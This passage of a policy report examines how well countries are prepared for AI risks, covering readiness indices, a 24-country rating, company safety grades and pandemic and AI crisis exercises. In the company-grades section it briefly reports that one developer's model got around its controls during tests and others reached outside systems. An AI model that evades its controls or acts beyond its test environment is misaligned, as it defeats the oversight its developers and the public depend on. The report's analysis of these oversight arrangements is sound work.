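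Tran separates capacity, meaning resources and formal arrangements, from evidence that the arrangements operate and evidence that they have led anyone to correct a mistake. The OECD.AI Index and the IMF's index both mostly measure capacity. The OECD.AI Index scores 38 countries on research, infrastructure, skills, policy and international cooperation. France scores 0.71 for its policy environment, well above the median of 0.44. This score records that France has policies, but not what happened when somebody complained about a harmful AI system or whether any official had the power to switch the system off. The IMF's index has the same limitation.

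These scores also depend on how much information outsiders can find. China ranked eighth in Oxford Insights' 2025 edition, up from 23rd in 2024. Iida and colleagues could find little information on its government projects and on how widely it uses AI, so they believe it should rank higher still. Oxford Insights changed its method between the two editions, so the 15-place rise does not measure how much China improved.

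### Why the indices disagree

Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared seven indices at Torcuato Di Tella University in Buenos Aires. The average correlation between pairs of the five major ones was 47 percent, or 0.47 on the usual scale. Adding two newer indices of AI governance lowered it to 0.33. The averages conceal enormous variation:

| Pair of indices | Correlation |
|---|---|
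| Oxford Insights and IMF | 0.93 |
| Tortoise Media and Stanford | 0.88 |
| IMF and Stanford | 0.32 |
| Tortoise Media and OECD Going Digital | 0.05 |
| Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford | −0.44 |

Much of the disagreement between the indices is harmless. Stanford's index gives higher scores for research and building AI models, while the Global Index on Responsible AI gives higher scores for protecting human rights, so there is no reason to expect the same countries to lead both. The OECD's Going Digital measures are not specific to AI.

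The parts of the indices that cover the same subject provide better evidence of a problem. For innovation and research, Levy Yeyati found an average correlation of 0.58, with individual pairs ranging from 0.02 to 0.86. Government policy matters more for risk, and the correlations there also vary. Oxford Insights' score for governance and ethics correlates at 0.85 with the IMF's score for regulation and ethics, but Tortoise Media's score for government strategy correlates at only 0.30 with the same IMF score.

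Coverage explains part of the disagreement too. Stanford's index covers 36 countries, so it can be compared with the IMF's only for those countries. This leaves out pairs that are easy to rank, such as the United States and Chad. Suppose two indices have a correlation of 0.9 across all countries. Within a group whose scores on one index are a third as spread out, the expected correlation is about 0.57, even though neither index has become less accurate.

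Ranks are also hard to compare directly because the indexes cover different numbers of countries. Levy Yeyati reports a spread of 61 places for India, from 4th in Stanford's index to 65th in the IMF's, but 65th out of 174 is still in the top 40 percent. Relative to the number of countries ranked, India's weakest result is 34th out of 40 in the AGILE Index, one of the two newer AI governance scores.

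The close agreement between Oxford Insights' scores and the IMF's doesn't show that either set is right. Both give higher scores for infrastructure, skills and regulation, and rich countries tend to have more of all three. In Levy Yeyati's regressions, income per head and whether a country is in Latin America and the Caribbean together explain 39 percent of the variation in Oxford Insights' scores and 43 percent in the IMF's. Two pandemic preparedness scores also agreed closely before COVID-19, and neither predicted which countries would do best. Levy Yeyati used Oxford Insights' 2023 edition, so the correlation may have changed since Oxford Insights introduced the new question.

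### Investing for the index

Levy Yeyati also argues that governments "invest for the index", doing what earns points instead of what their citizens need. Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI includes a target of ranking among the top 15 countries in AI. The United Arab Emirates created prominent AI ministries and recruited foreign experts, partly, in his view, to rise in the rankings. He adds that several Latin American governments have published national AI strategies, often in English, with hardly any money to carry them out.

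The Saudi target is well documented, but it doesn't show that the country wasted money, since investments that raise a score may also be useful. The claim about the Emirates depends on guessing the government's motives, and Levy Yeyati himself calls the Latin American evidence anecdotal. A stronger test would check whether cheap items that raise an index score, such as publishing a strategy, spread faster than the staff and budgets needed to use them, especially in countries that had announced a target rank.

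Even so, governments do have an incentive to act just to gain points, and this is probably more dangerous for risk scores than for scores of AI use. People will soon complain about a useless digital service, but an emergency plan that nobody could carry out may look fine for years.

To weaken the incentive, Levy Yeyati proposes an adaptive index without a ranking. Every country would report on some common foundations, then choose further modules and weights to suit its own goals. Lenders would not use the results. Governments would no longer gain by overtaking their neighbours, but they could choose modules and weights that favour what they already do well. He would also keep a conventional composite score for comparing countries, which would presumably preserve some of the old incentive.

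### A 24-country assessment of readiness for AI risks

The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, produced its assessment with researchers from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge was one of three co-leads. The contributors included technology companies such as Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu, as well as the British Standards Institution and SaferAI, a French group that works on AI risk management.

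China is among the 24 countries, so the producers had an interest in the results. Two of the writers, Zeng Yi and Lu Enmeng, were also listed first and second as authors on the 2025 AGILE Index, which ranked China first, 0.2 points ahead of the United States. In the editions that Levy Yeyati used, Oxford Insights ranked China 23rd and the IMF ranked it 29th. This is a good reason to look at the rating rules, which the World Internet Conference published in full, though it is not evidence of bias in either direction. The conference also chose not to publish overall country scores or a ranking, which gives governments less reason to invest for the sake of a score or rank.

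The assessment covers civilian uses of AI and worked in three steps:

1. For each country, researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no items, such as whether the law obliges anyone to report AI incidents. They recorded laws and institutions as they stood on August 31, 2026, and actions from January 2024 up to that date.
2. They combined the items into 22 indicators, each with written conditions for five tiers, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. A country received the highest tier whose conditions it met.
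3. They grouped the indicators into six dimensions: institutions; technical safety and evaluation; verification and compliance; monitoring, warning and response; accountability; and international coordination and capacity building. They then counted how many countries had reached tier S or A, which they describe as having "relatively stable arrangements".

Researchers didn't add up points, so a country could not make up for a missing essential with many minor items. For example, a country that had never published a record of handling an AI incident would get only a B for incident reporting, even if it had an official reporting channel, a legal duty to use it and an arrangement for sharing the reports.

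| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A | What tier A requires |
|---|---|---|
| Standard-setting | About two thirds | National AI standards, membership of the international committee on AI standards, and one supporting item, such as a work plan |
| Risk monitoring | About two thirds | A body responsible for monitoring AI risks, an official risk report, and either regular reports or public warnings |
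| Emergency response | About 40% | An emergency plan covering AI, an arrangement for coordination, review or recovery, and either an exercise or a real response |
| Cross-border notification and exercises | Under 30% | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and either an information-sharing agreement or a joint notice |
| Incident reporting | About a quarter | An official channel, a duty to report, and a published record of handling a specific incident |
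| Deployment controls | About a fifth | Rules on deployment or risk reduction, a procedure for stopping a system, and at least one real suspension, withdrawal or restriction |

Each of the 24 countries accounts for about four percentage points. Incident reporting, at a quarter (six countries), and deployment controls, at a fifth (about five), are therefore nearly level. Standard-setting, at about 16 countries, is much too far ahead of both for rounding to explain the difference.

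High-income countries did better overall. Eight upper-middle-income countries and three poorer ones (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) had similar results, though three countries are too few to support a general conclusion. The World Internet Conference selected countries partly because they published enough information to assess. If the countries it left out have done less, the worldwide shares are lower than those in the table.

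The shortage of official incident reports makes it harder to tell how much more common AI incidents are becoming. The OECD counted about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in the news in 2024 and about 4,600 in 2025, and the total for the first eight months of 2026 was already higher than for all of 2025. The World Internet Conference acknowledges that changes in media coverage or in how the OECD collects stories could account for some of the rise. Official reports could help determine how much, but most of the 24 countries don't have a working system for collecting them.

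### Documents and records of action

A government can meet the conditions for standard-setting almost entirely through formal steps, such as adopting an international AI standard word for word, joining the committee that writes such standards, and publishing a plan for further work. The conditions for monitoring also require only that a body be assigned responsibility and that there be some publications. The scores do not measure whether that body has ever identified a risk before the press reported it.

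The conditions for incident reporting and deployment controls are harder to meet because they require the authorities to have taken some action. The assessment therefore compares the share of countries that have put something in writing with the share that have also used what they wrote. The second share would be smaller even if governments were equally serious about all of these tasks.

The difference in conditions probably doesn't explain the whole contrast. More than half of the countries reached tier A for AI laws, which requires AI-specific legislation or rules and some action on a specific product. But these conditions are fairly loose, since a bill still before parliament can count as legislation and a meeting between a regulator and a company can count as action, whereas deployment controls require a suspension, withdrawal or restriction. Publishing how many countries met each of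 the 130 items would show how much of the contrast remains when only documents are compared.

Records of action are also an imperfect measure, because they depend on regulators having had something to act on. A regulator with clear powers and good staff cannot reach tier A for deployment controls if there are no dangerous products on the market, while a weaker regulator that once ordered a chatbot offline might. A single suspension, which may have taken months of argument, is also little evidence of whether the authorities could stop a fast-moving incident in a day.

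Relying on public evidence causes errors in both directions. A "no" means that researchers found nothing, and the World Internet Conference warns that the arrangement may still exist. Governments often keep emergency plans and exercises confidential, so the figures for those could be too low. Levy Yeyati similarly complains that AI indices in general overlook work documented mainly in Spanish or Portuguese.

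Some of the evidence also comes from companies. A country can reach tier A for adversarial testing, in which testers try to make an AI system misbehave, if its companies or research institutes publish enough test results. A country with a leading AI developer could therefore receive a high rating even if nobody in its government can check the developer's work. Fewer than 40 percent of countries reached tier A for adversarial testing.

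The ratings are not all independent. EU regulations count for France, Germany and Italy, so one new regulation could change the ratings of all three, an eighth of the sample. Membership of the committee on AI standards counts towards both standard-setting and international participation, two of the three indicators with the best results.

### From readiness ratings to a gap

The World Internet Conference links each of five types of AI risk to between three and five indicators and plots the average share of countries in tier S or A, but it describes severity only in words. The table below estimates the gap by multiplying the share of countries below tier A by the Delphi panel's estimate of the chance of catastrophe by late 2030. The estimates are for the closest matches on the panel's list, which are weapons and cyberattacks for misuse, false information for information integrity, and dangerous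 capabilities for catastrophic risks.

| Type of risk | Linked indicators (countries in tier S or A, out of 24) | Average | Chance of catastrophe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Adversarial testing (9), deployment controls (5), incident reporting (6), monitoring (16), cross-border notification (7) | 36% | 21.0% | 13.5 |
| Information integrity | Disclosure (10), cross-border enforcement (7), public participation (9), international participation (13) | 41% | 12.8% | 7.6 |
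| Catastrophic and existential | Safety research (11), adversarial testing (9), deployment controls (5), independent verification (10), cross-border notification (7) | 35% | 21.5% | 14.0 |

The five counts for misuse, for example, add up to 43 out of a possible 120, or 36 percent. Multiplying the remaining 64 percent by 21.0 gives 13.5. The counts come from rounded shares, so some may be off by one or two.

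Catastrophic risks have the largest gap, by a small margin. They share three of their five indicators with misuse, so the difference in readiness depends on the other two. Incident reporting and monitoring add 22 to the total for misuse, and safety research and verification add 21 to the total for catastrophic risks. A change in one country's rating could remove this one-point difference.

The choice of indicators has a much larger effect. The World Internet Conference says that preventing severe harm requires monitoring whether AI systems have become dangerously capable, yet it does not link its monitoring indicator to catastrophic risks. Adding the indicator to that category would raise its average readiness to 40 percent and reduce its gap to 12.8, leaving misuse with the largest gap. If someone instead dropped the indicator from misuse because they considered monitoring mostly paperwork,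 the misuse gap would grow to 15.1.

The results differ even more with a single indicator. The gap for misuse is 7.0 using monitoring alone, which is smaller than the gap for information integrity, and 16.6 using deployment controls alone. Both calculations use the same risk, experts and 24 countries. Choosing between them requires evidence about which arrangements reduce harm, and the assessment doesn't provide any. Researchers studying pandemics could at least compare individual indicators with deaths.

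Averaging across countries creates another problem, because some countries matter more than others for certain tasks. Every country needs its own emergency response, but deployment controls matter most in the handful of countries that are home to most of the leading AI developers. A single average gives a missing deployment control in Ethiopia the same weight as one in the United States. If the five countries with strong deployment controls include those where most leading developers are based, the world is better protected than a share of one fifth suggests. If they don't, it is worse protected.

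### General resilience

The World Internet Conference counts only rules, duties and reporting channels that deal specifically with AI, not general cybersecurity rules. Yet if an AI-assisted attack shut down a hospital network, much of the response would fall to the ordinary computer emergency team and to hospital staff working on paper. They would need the same skills if a person had written the malicious code. A country with excellent cyber defences but no AI policy could therefore score lower in this assessment than one with an AI policy but poor defences.

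The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework starts from these general conditions. Gandhi and colleagues sort indicators into three groups:

- **Vulnerability** covers background conditions that make a society easier to harm, such as poverty, a weak health system or heavy reliance on digital services.
- **Coping capacity** covers the means of responding straight after a shock, such as emergency services, security specialists and medical stockpiles.
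- **Adaptive capacity** covers longer-term measures that lower the risk, such as training more specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

Most readiness scores leave out vulnerability, even though COVID-19 deaths were more closely correlated with background conditions, such as effective government, than with dedicated preparations. Including vulnerability can reverse the meaning of an indicator. Digital infrastructure raises a country's score in the IMF's index, but reliance on digital services counts as a vulnerability to cyberattacks in Gandhi and colleagues' framework. Both treatments are reasonable, because a country that moves all its hospital records online is readier to use AI but also has more to lose in a cyberattack.

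The framework covers only cyber, chemical and biological risks. Gandhi and colleagues considered adding the loss of human control over AI, but concluded that researchers had not yet defined it well enough to say what a society would need. AI-specific scores cover this risk better. The World Internet Conference, for example, rates whether official rules limit what AI agents may do and require human approval for high-risk actions, and about a third of the countries it rated reached tier S or A.

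Some of the framework's suggested indicators come close to measuring abilities, such as how quickly organisations install security updates. Others only show that a document exists, such as a health emergency plan. When Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, they took much of their biological data from the Global Health Security Index, whose performance during COVID-19 was disputed, and they found no cybersecurity index that published usable detail. They still made specific recommendations, including larger medical stockpiles, screening of orders for chemical and biological materials, and better security practice in government.

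Gandhi and colleagues also suggest that AI companies could use the results to set safeguards country by country, for example by making a model refuse more requests where cyber defences are weak. This seems less promising because an attacker can use a model in one country against a hospital in another, so the safeguards would have to reflect the weakest likely target, wherever the user is.

### Grades for companies

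The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, grades companies instead of countries. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, a panel of independent experts graded eight AI developers on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company got better than a D for "existential safety", which covers its plans for controlling far more capable systems. The panel relied mainly on published policies, company disclosures and questionnaire answers, with some model test results, so companies can earn more credit by disclosing more. Less than a year later, models from both of the top-graded companies affected real computer systems during tests. According to the World Internet Conference, OpenAI's model got around its controls, while Anthropic's models reached outside systems because a test environment was badly configured.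 These incidents don't prove the grades wrong, because a C+ is not a high grade and companies that test more capable models have more chances for something to go wrong. To find out whether the grades predict incidents, researchers would need incident records from all eight companies, including those that disclose the least.

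## Crisis exercises, from influenza to AI

Most country scores rely on documents, whereas a crisis exercise lets observers watch officials respond to an invented emergency. Large pandemic exercises in the UK in 2016 and the US in 2019 found serious weaknesses, and several of them reappeared during COVID-19. By June 2020, the UK had completed work on only 8 of the 22 lessons from its exercise. AI exercises have so far been smaller, and governments have published little about the ones they ran themselves.

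### How an exercise produces a measurement

Hypothetical country A has a plan for a cyberattack on its hospitals but has never rehearsed it. To run an exercise, organisers would write a scenario and divide it into timed developments, known as injects. For example, at 9:00 one hospital reports that it can't open patient records, at 9:40 two more report the same problem, and at 10:15 a journalist asks whether patients are safe. The players are the officials and hospital managers who would handle a real attack. Observers record who decides what and when, and the organisers compare this record with the plan.

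If the plan gives the duty officer 15 minutes to reach the network operator and the officer takes two hours, the exercise has measured a delay of 105 minutes. After-action reports often describe such problems only in words, such as by noting that roles were unclear, which makes exercises hard to compare. A useful report also lists corrections, with a responsible person and a deadline for each, so that someone can later check whether they were made. UNMC's *After Action Report*, a template for reviewing the response to COVID-19, includes an "improvement plan matrix" for this purpose.

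Seminars and tabletops are discussion-based. In operational exercises, such as drills and functional exercises, players have to carry out their decisions, at least up to the point of moving real patients or supplies.

The *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), describes two tabletop exercises and a seminar, followed in August 2019 by a four-day functional exercise involving more than 35 operations centres. A control team in Washington oversaw the functional exercise, and a "simulation cell" played the states, agencies and companies that were not taking part.

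The August exercise exposed problems that a tabletop discussion would probably have missed. Illinois and Chicago asked to redirect federal grants to the simulated emergency. Federal officials agreed verbally to lift the restrictions for 30 days but didn't confirm it in writing, and local authorities could not have spent the money without written approval. In a tabletop, someone would have said the state would ask for a waiver, and the group would have moved on.

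### Exercise Cygnus

The UK held Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, more than 950 people took part. They came from 13 government departments, the devolved governments, the health services of England and Wales, Public Health England, eight local emergency-planning groups and six prisons. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that affected up to half the population and caused 200,000 to 400,000 extra deaths. Participants worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre.

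The exercise report concluded that the UK's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Hospitals, social care and the services that handle the dead could not expand enough. Organisations had planned separately, and some officials relied on memories of the mild 2009 influenza pandemic instead of consulting the plans. Hospitals intended to free beds by moving patients into social care, which would have needed much more support to take them.

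Ministers discussed the results in February 2017 at a subcommittee of the National Security Council, but nobody there mentioned the main conclusion. They agreed that officials should plan for several kinds of pandemic, look at more radical ways to control transmission, and consider encouraging people in non-essential jobs to stay at home. The government then set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which left all three out of its work plan. The subcommittee never met again, and the board did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019.

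In June 2020, a government progress table listed 14 of the 22 lessons as incomplete, so probably eight at most had been completed by early 2020, and even that count may be too high. *The government's preparedness for the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, lists five results of the work that followed Cygnus, and three were drafts. One of the drafts was very useful, because it became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, the emergency law Parliament passed in March 2020.

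Several of the failures recurred in 2020. Social care planning was still unfinished when English hospitals discharged about 25,000 patients into care homes in March and April. In February and March, a government working group reviewed 76 departments' and agencies' pandemic plans and rated 82 percent of them unable to meet the demands of any actual incident. The same share had no evidence of being tested in the previous year. Only nine of the 76 had mostly or fully considered what to do if a supplier or partner failed. After an even earlier exercise, Winter Willow in 2007, organisations had been warned to coordinate their plans with those of their partners.

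Officials blamed much of the delay on preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal. The Cabinet Office's emergency-planning unit assigned 56 of its 94 staff to that work. This explains some of the delay, but the unit's director had already warned in August 2017 that the influenza programme lacked resources, and the board missed its original deadline of early 2018 before the no-deal preparations peaked. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that the influenza work would have been late anyway. The no-deal preparations also had some benefits, including about 15,000 extra staff and a better understanding of supply chains.

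### The influenza assumption

Cygnus simulated an influenza pandemic because the government considered influenza the most serious pandemic threat. The National Risk Register, the public version of a classified risk assessment, ranked an influenza pandemic as the country's top non-malicious risk from 2008 until COVID-19. Officials planned for each risk using one "reasonable worst-case scenario". In 2019, the influenza scenario involved 820,000 deaths, while the only other scenario for a human infectious disease involved 200.

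The second figure came from the outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease, in 2002 and 2003. The government's scientific advisers had warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger outbreak, but planners used the SARS figures as if they covered every new disease except influenza. As a result, the assessment did not include a coronavirus pandemic.

This error would have been hard to detect by comparing importance with preparedness. An analyst in 2019 could have concluded that the gap was small, because the government ranked pandemic influenza first and had been writing plans for it since 2005. But the ranking and the plans were both about influenza, so neither was informative about a disease that officials hadn't considered. Merging the categories into "pandemics" would have hidden the problem completely.

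The influenza plans were still of some use. Public Health England adapted its method for tracking the first few hundred cases, and the government had a stockpile of protective equipment, though it was too small to meet demand. Katharine Hammond, who ran the emergency-planning unit, told the inquiry that it lacked the capacity to prepare for several pandemic scenarios. That concern is reasonable, but one additional scenario for a widespread, non-influenza virus would have covered much of what was missing. The inquiry considered such an outbreak foreseeable because two coronavirus diseases, SARS and MERS, had appeared within the previous two decades.

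In February 2016, Exercise Alice rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus. The scenario began with three patients in England and grew to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 possible contacts. Participants discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its MERS outbreak the year before. The exercise produced 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea's response and a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation. The health department did not assign the actions to anyone, and neither of these two was completed. In September 2020, the department acknowledged that understanding Asian countries' responses sooner might have helped it start building testing systems earlier.

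No exercise anywhere in the UK rehearsed mass testing, large-scale contact tracing or a lockdown. The Royal Academy of Engineering later advised the government to plan for a range of scenarios for each risk. It also recommended giving less weight to likelihood and more to impact and preparedness when setting priorities, because likelihood is often hard to estimate.

### Crimson Contagion

The August 2019 exercise in the US used another influenza virus, H7N9. In the scenario, tourists caught it in China and carried it home, and the first American case appeared in Chicago. The exercise began 47 days later, when forecasters expected 110 million Americans to fall ill and 586,000 to die. The participants came from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 15 tribal nations, 87 hospitals and more than 100 private organisations.

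The plans put HHS in charge of the federal response, but it had no power to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay them for their help. Some officials took the plans to mean that HHS led everything. Others thought it led only the medical response, while the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) managed the wider consequences. During the exercise, both agencies sent briefings to the White House, so officials were unsure which version was authoritative. State officials did not know how to request supplies or why the federal government had refused some of their requests.

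The after-action report's covering memo is dated 9 December 2019, and the report itself is dated January 2020, the month the US confirmed its first COVID-19 case. HHS does not appear to have published a count of completed recommendations like the one for Cygnus. HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the administration had done little about many of the lessons. But hardly anyone could have completed the larger recommendations in time, which included new laws, a $10 billion emergency fund and more domestic manufacturing.

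| Problem identified in the exercise | What happened in 2020 |
|---|---|
| HHS could not direct other departments | The White House transferred coordination of the response to FEMA in March |
| The US made too few masks and other medical supplies, and imports would not fill the gap | Hospitals ran short of masks and other protective equipment |
| Extra money from Congress could take more than two months to arrive | Congress approved $8.3 billion on 5 March, ten days after the White House asked for money |
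| FEMA's disaster fund was probably unavailable for a pandemic | The president declared a nationwide emergency on 13 March, which gave access to the fund |

The first two problems recurred much as the exercise had predicted. The other two were easier to overcome because politicians acted faster and interpreted the law more generously than the players had expected. The exercise was therefore good for identifying weak points but less reliable for predicting which ones would delay the response.

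Federal agencies held many exercises on biological threats before COVID-19 but did not routinely analyze the results together. GAO's *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021), a report by the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, identified 74 such exercises between 2009 and 2019 that involved several agencies. GAO looked closely at 19 after-action reports, 11 from exercises and eight from real outbreaks, and identified more than 500 separate findings. Because agencies did not routinely look for patterns and underlying causes across these results, they could find the same weakness repeatedly without noticing that it recurred.

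### RAND's exercises for European officials

The research organisation RAND worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, on three exercises on AI for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each session had 15 to 20 participants, who played members of a national cabinet (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*).

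The scenario concerned FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer had received public funding and political backing. In the first of two turns, criminals used the model for many cyberattacks. The cabinet could press the developer to act, but only by admitting a mistake and harming a company it had promoted. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards. Its weights were open, meaning that anyone could download and run it, so the government no longer had a developer that could restrict access.

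The players had to decide whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, whether to act against the company, how to protect vital services, and whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely. Shamir and colleagues report several obstacles:

- **No escalation thresholds.** Nobody had agreed in advance when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.
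- **No baseline of exposed infrastructure.** National agencies had not assessed how vulnerable essential services and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so the players could not decide which to protect first.
- **Dependence on the developer.** The government could not test the model itself and had to rely on what the company chose to disclose.
- **Slow diplomacy.** International negotiations could not keep up with the crisis.

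The finding about thresholds is the most convincing, because it describes how players spent their time. It also suggests an inexpensive correction. A government could decide, for example, that ministers will meet if attacks close three hospitals within a day. A trigger based on damage would be more practical than one based on AI involvement, which investigators may need weeks to confirm.

The other findings are harder to interpret, because players in a simulated cabinet know only what the organisers tell them. If the organisers provide no assessment of exposed infrastructure, the players will lack one even if the real cybersecurity agency has a good one. A researcher could settle this by asking the agencies what assessments they have. The scenario also created some of the dependence on the developer. The conclusion that governments need their own technical experts is plausible, but it fits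 the mission of the AI Security Institute, whose main work is testing AI models for the UK government.

Each session also consisted of one group making one series of decisions, so the sample size for a question such as how quickly a cabinet recognises a crisis is three, even though about 50 officials took part.

### What governments have published about AI exercises

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first AI tabletop exercise with private companies in June 2024. According to CISA, more than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated security incident involving an AI system. They included staff from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). CISA did not disclose details of the incident, and Axios described withholding them as standard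 practice. The web page for CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists two exercises. In January 2025, CISA drew on both to publish a guide to sharing information about AI security incidents. The guide describes what companies and agencies should do, so outsiders still can't tell how well the participants did it.

Public results from government-run AI exercises in 2025 and 2026 are scarce. RAND's European sessions are the closest substitute, since a government institute helped develop them and the players were serving officials. The World Internet Conference found evidence of multinational exercises with AI scenarios, so other governments have probably held exercises without publishing the results.

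Research organisations have published more. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which an AI-generated virus was accidentally released and caused a pandemic. It was run ten times with 119 participants, including senior US officials. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), participants wanted faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan written before the crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, simulated a possible loss of control over an AI system at a leading developer and gave players only ambiguous intelligence (*Responding to the Unknown*).

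Running the same scenario repeatedly is an improvement because it helps separate a general problem from the habits of one group, but ten groups is still a small sample. If seven of the ten made the same mistake, the 95 percent interval for the share of similar groups making it would run from about 40 to 89 percent.

### Weaknesses of the method

The choice of scenario determines which weaknesses an exercise can find. Cygnus began in the seventh week of a pandemic and Crimson Contagion on day 47, when the chance to contain the virus had largely gone, so neither tested the decisions of the first few weeks. AI exercises could repeat this mistake, for example if they always begin with an attack that everybody recognises as serious. A capability matrix can cover more scenarios because it checks a government's abilities against them on paper, but it doesn't let observers see how people act.

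Players also know that the crisis isn't real. An official who moves against FlowGPT's developer won't lose an election or face angry investors, and so may act sooner than a real minister would. But the pressure of a real crisis can make leaders bolder, as it did when the US opened its disaster fund in 2020, so it is hard to predict whether an exercise will overstate or understate how readily they would act. A four-hour tabletop exercise also can't reproduce the exhaustion and staff turnover of an emergency that lasts for months.

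Secrecy makes exercise results harder to use. Crimson Contagion's report carried instructions to share it only with people who needed to know, and HHS released it in September 2020 after a freedom of information request. England's Local Government Association, which represents councils, obtained the Cygnus report in 2020 only because another organisation had gone to court. The association did not learn of Exercise Alice until 2022. Its chief executive told the inquiry that knowing about the potential importance of quarantine would have changed local planning.

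Governments can legitimately conceal some details, especially about cyberattacks, because a list of undefended systems would help an attacker. Officials may also be more candid in private. But neither reason applies to a finding such as confusion over which department is in charge. A government could publish that finding and the deadline for correcting it without naming any vulnerable system.

The most serious objection is that an exercise can create confidence without improving anything. Matt Hancock, who became UK health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that he found the structure set up after Cygnus reassuring. A few months after he took office, the board stopped meeting for a year. The inquiry concluded that exercises and reports had become "an end in themselves". This may help explain why scores for rehearsing response plans had almost no correlation with COVID-19 mortality.

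### Coordination failures that documents hide

Despite these problems, exercises can reveal failures that a review of documents would miss. The American plans put HHS in charge, but an exercise showed that officials understood this in two different ways and that state health departments did not know where to send information.

Three years before the Global Health Security Index ranked the UK second in the world, a UK government exercise found that the country could not cope with a severe pandemic. The exercise was more accurate than the ranking, and it identified particular services that needed help.

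Its overall verdict is weaker evidence than it seems, because organisers design exercises to strain institutions, and few end with a finding that all is well. The specific predictions about social care and hospital capacity are better evidence because they could have proved wrong.

The early US response to COVID-19 also offers some evidence of what happens when agencies don't practice together. In January and February 2020, US agencies brought citizens home from Wuhan and from a quarantined cruise ship. GAO found that the agencies had never tested their repatriation plans together for a pandemic, and that this inexperience contributed to serious coordination problems. One case can't establish that an exercise would have prevented them, but exercises tend to expose unclear roles, and it is much better to find those before a real evacuation.

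The inquiry concluded that the benefits of major exercises outweigh their costs. It recommended a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts to challenge the planning. It also called on governments to publish a report within three months of each emergency exercise and an action plan within six, except where national security prevents it. The UK Government (2025) now issues updates on each of the inquiry's recommendations. By June 2025 it had closed the recommendation for regular reports to Parliament on preparedness.

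### Measures that can be counted

Organisers could make exercises more comparable by recording a few numbers each time. Country A might hold one exercise on a hospital cyberattack and another a year later, with these invented results:

| Measure | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the first report to an order to disconnect the network | 190 minutes | 55 minutes |
| Players who named the same person as authorised to give that order | 5 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
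| Requests for help that received a usable answer | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Corrections from the first exercise marked complete | n/a | 12 of 15 |
| Completed corrections that worked when tested again | n/a | 7 of 12 |

To measure time to decision, observers need a fixed start and finish, such as the first hospital's report and an order from someone with the legal power to give it. In RAND's scenario, the equivalent would be the time the cabinet took to decide whether it faced a national crisis. Scoring speed alone would reward reckless decisions, so observers should also note whether the players had the information they needed and whether they later reversed the decision.

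Organisers can measure whether players agree on who is in charge by asking each of them to write down an answer before any discussion. This would take about a minute. On the first morning of Crimson Contagion, it would have exposed the confusion over whether HHS or FEMA was leading the response.

The second exercise should use a new scenario of similar difficulty. Otherwise, the players may do better only because they remember what comes next. Even then, a drop from 190 to 55 minutes could partly reflect an easier case or a more experienced duty officer, so several exercises would show the trend more reliably than two.

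The last two rows of the table show that the ministry completed 80 percent of its corrections, but only 7 of the original 15, or 47 percent, worked when tested. The second figure is a better measure of improvement. An official can complete a correction by circulating a new contact list, but a test may show that half the numbers are wrong.

Counts of completed corrections already exist for real governments:

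- **Exercise Cygnus:** 8 of 22 lessons (36 percent), after 44 months.
- **HHS's leadership in health emergencies:** 33 of 115 GAO recommendations since the 2007 fiscal year (29 percent), according to the Press Herald.
- **US agencies and COVID-19:** about half of GAO's 428 recommendations, as reported in Government Executive's *Agencies have only completed about half of GAO's COVID-19 recommendations* (2024).

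These shares are a poor basis for ranking governments, because the recommendations differ in age and difficulty, and only the first set came from a single exercise. Comparisons can mislead even when governments are working from the same list. Scotland had completed 14 of the 22 Cygnus lessons when the pandemic began, a much higher share than the UK-wide figure. But the eight it had not completed included fitting protective equipment to staff and expanding social care, which mattered a great deal in 2020.

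A simple count also encourages organisers to write easy recommendations and to close difficult ones early. This would be harder if the most important corrections were marked before work began and someone outside the responsible department decided when each was complete. The auditors would also need a list of corrections to work from, but a speaker discussing GAO's biodefence work told Federal News Network that the US had never carried out a truly comprehensive after-action review of COVID-19.

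## Checking government capabilities against many AI scenarios

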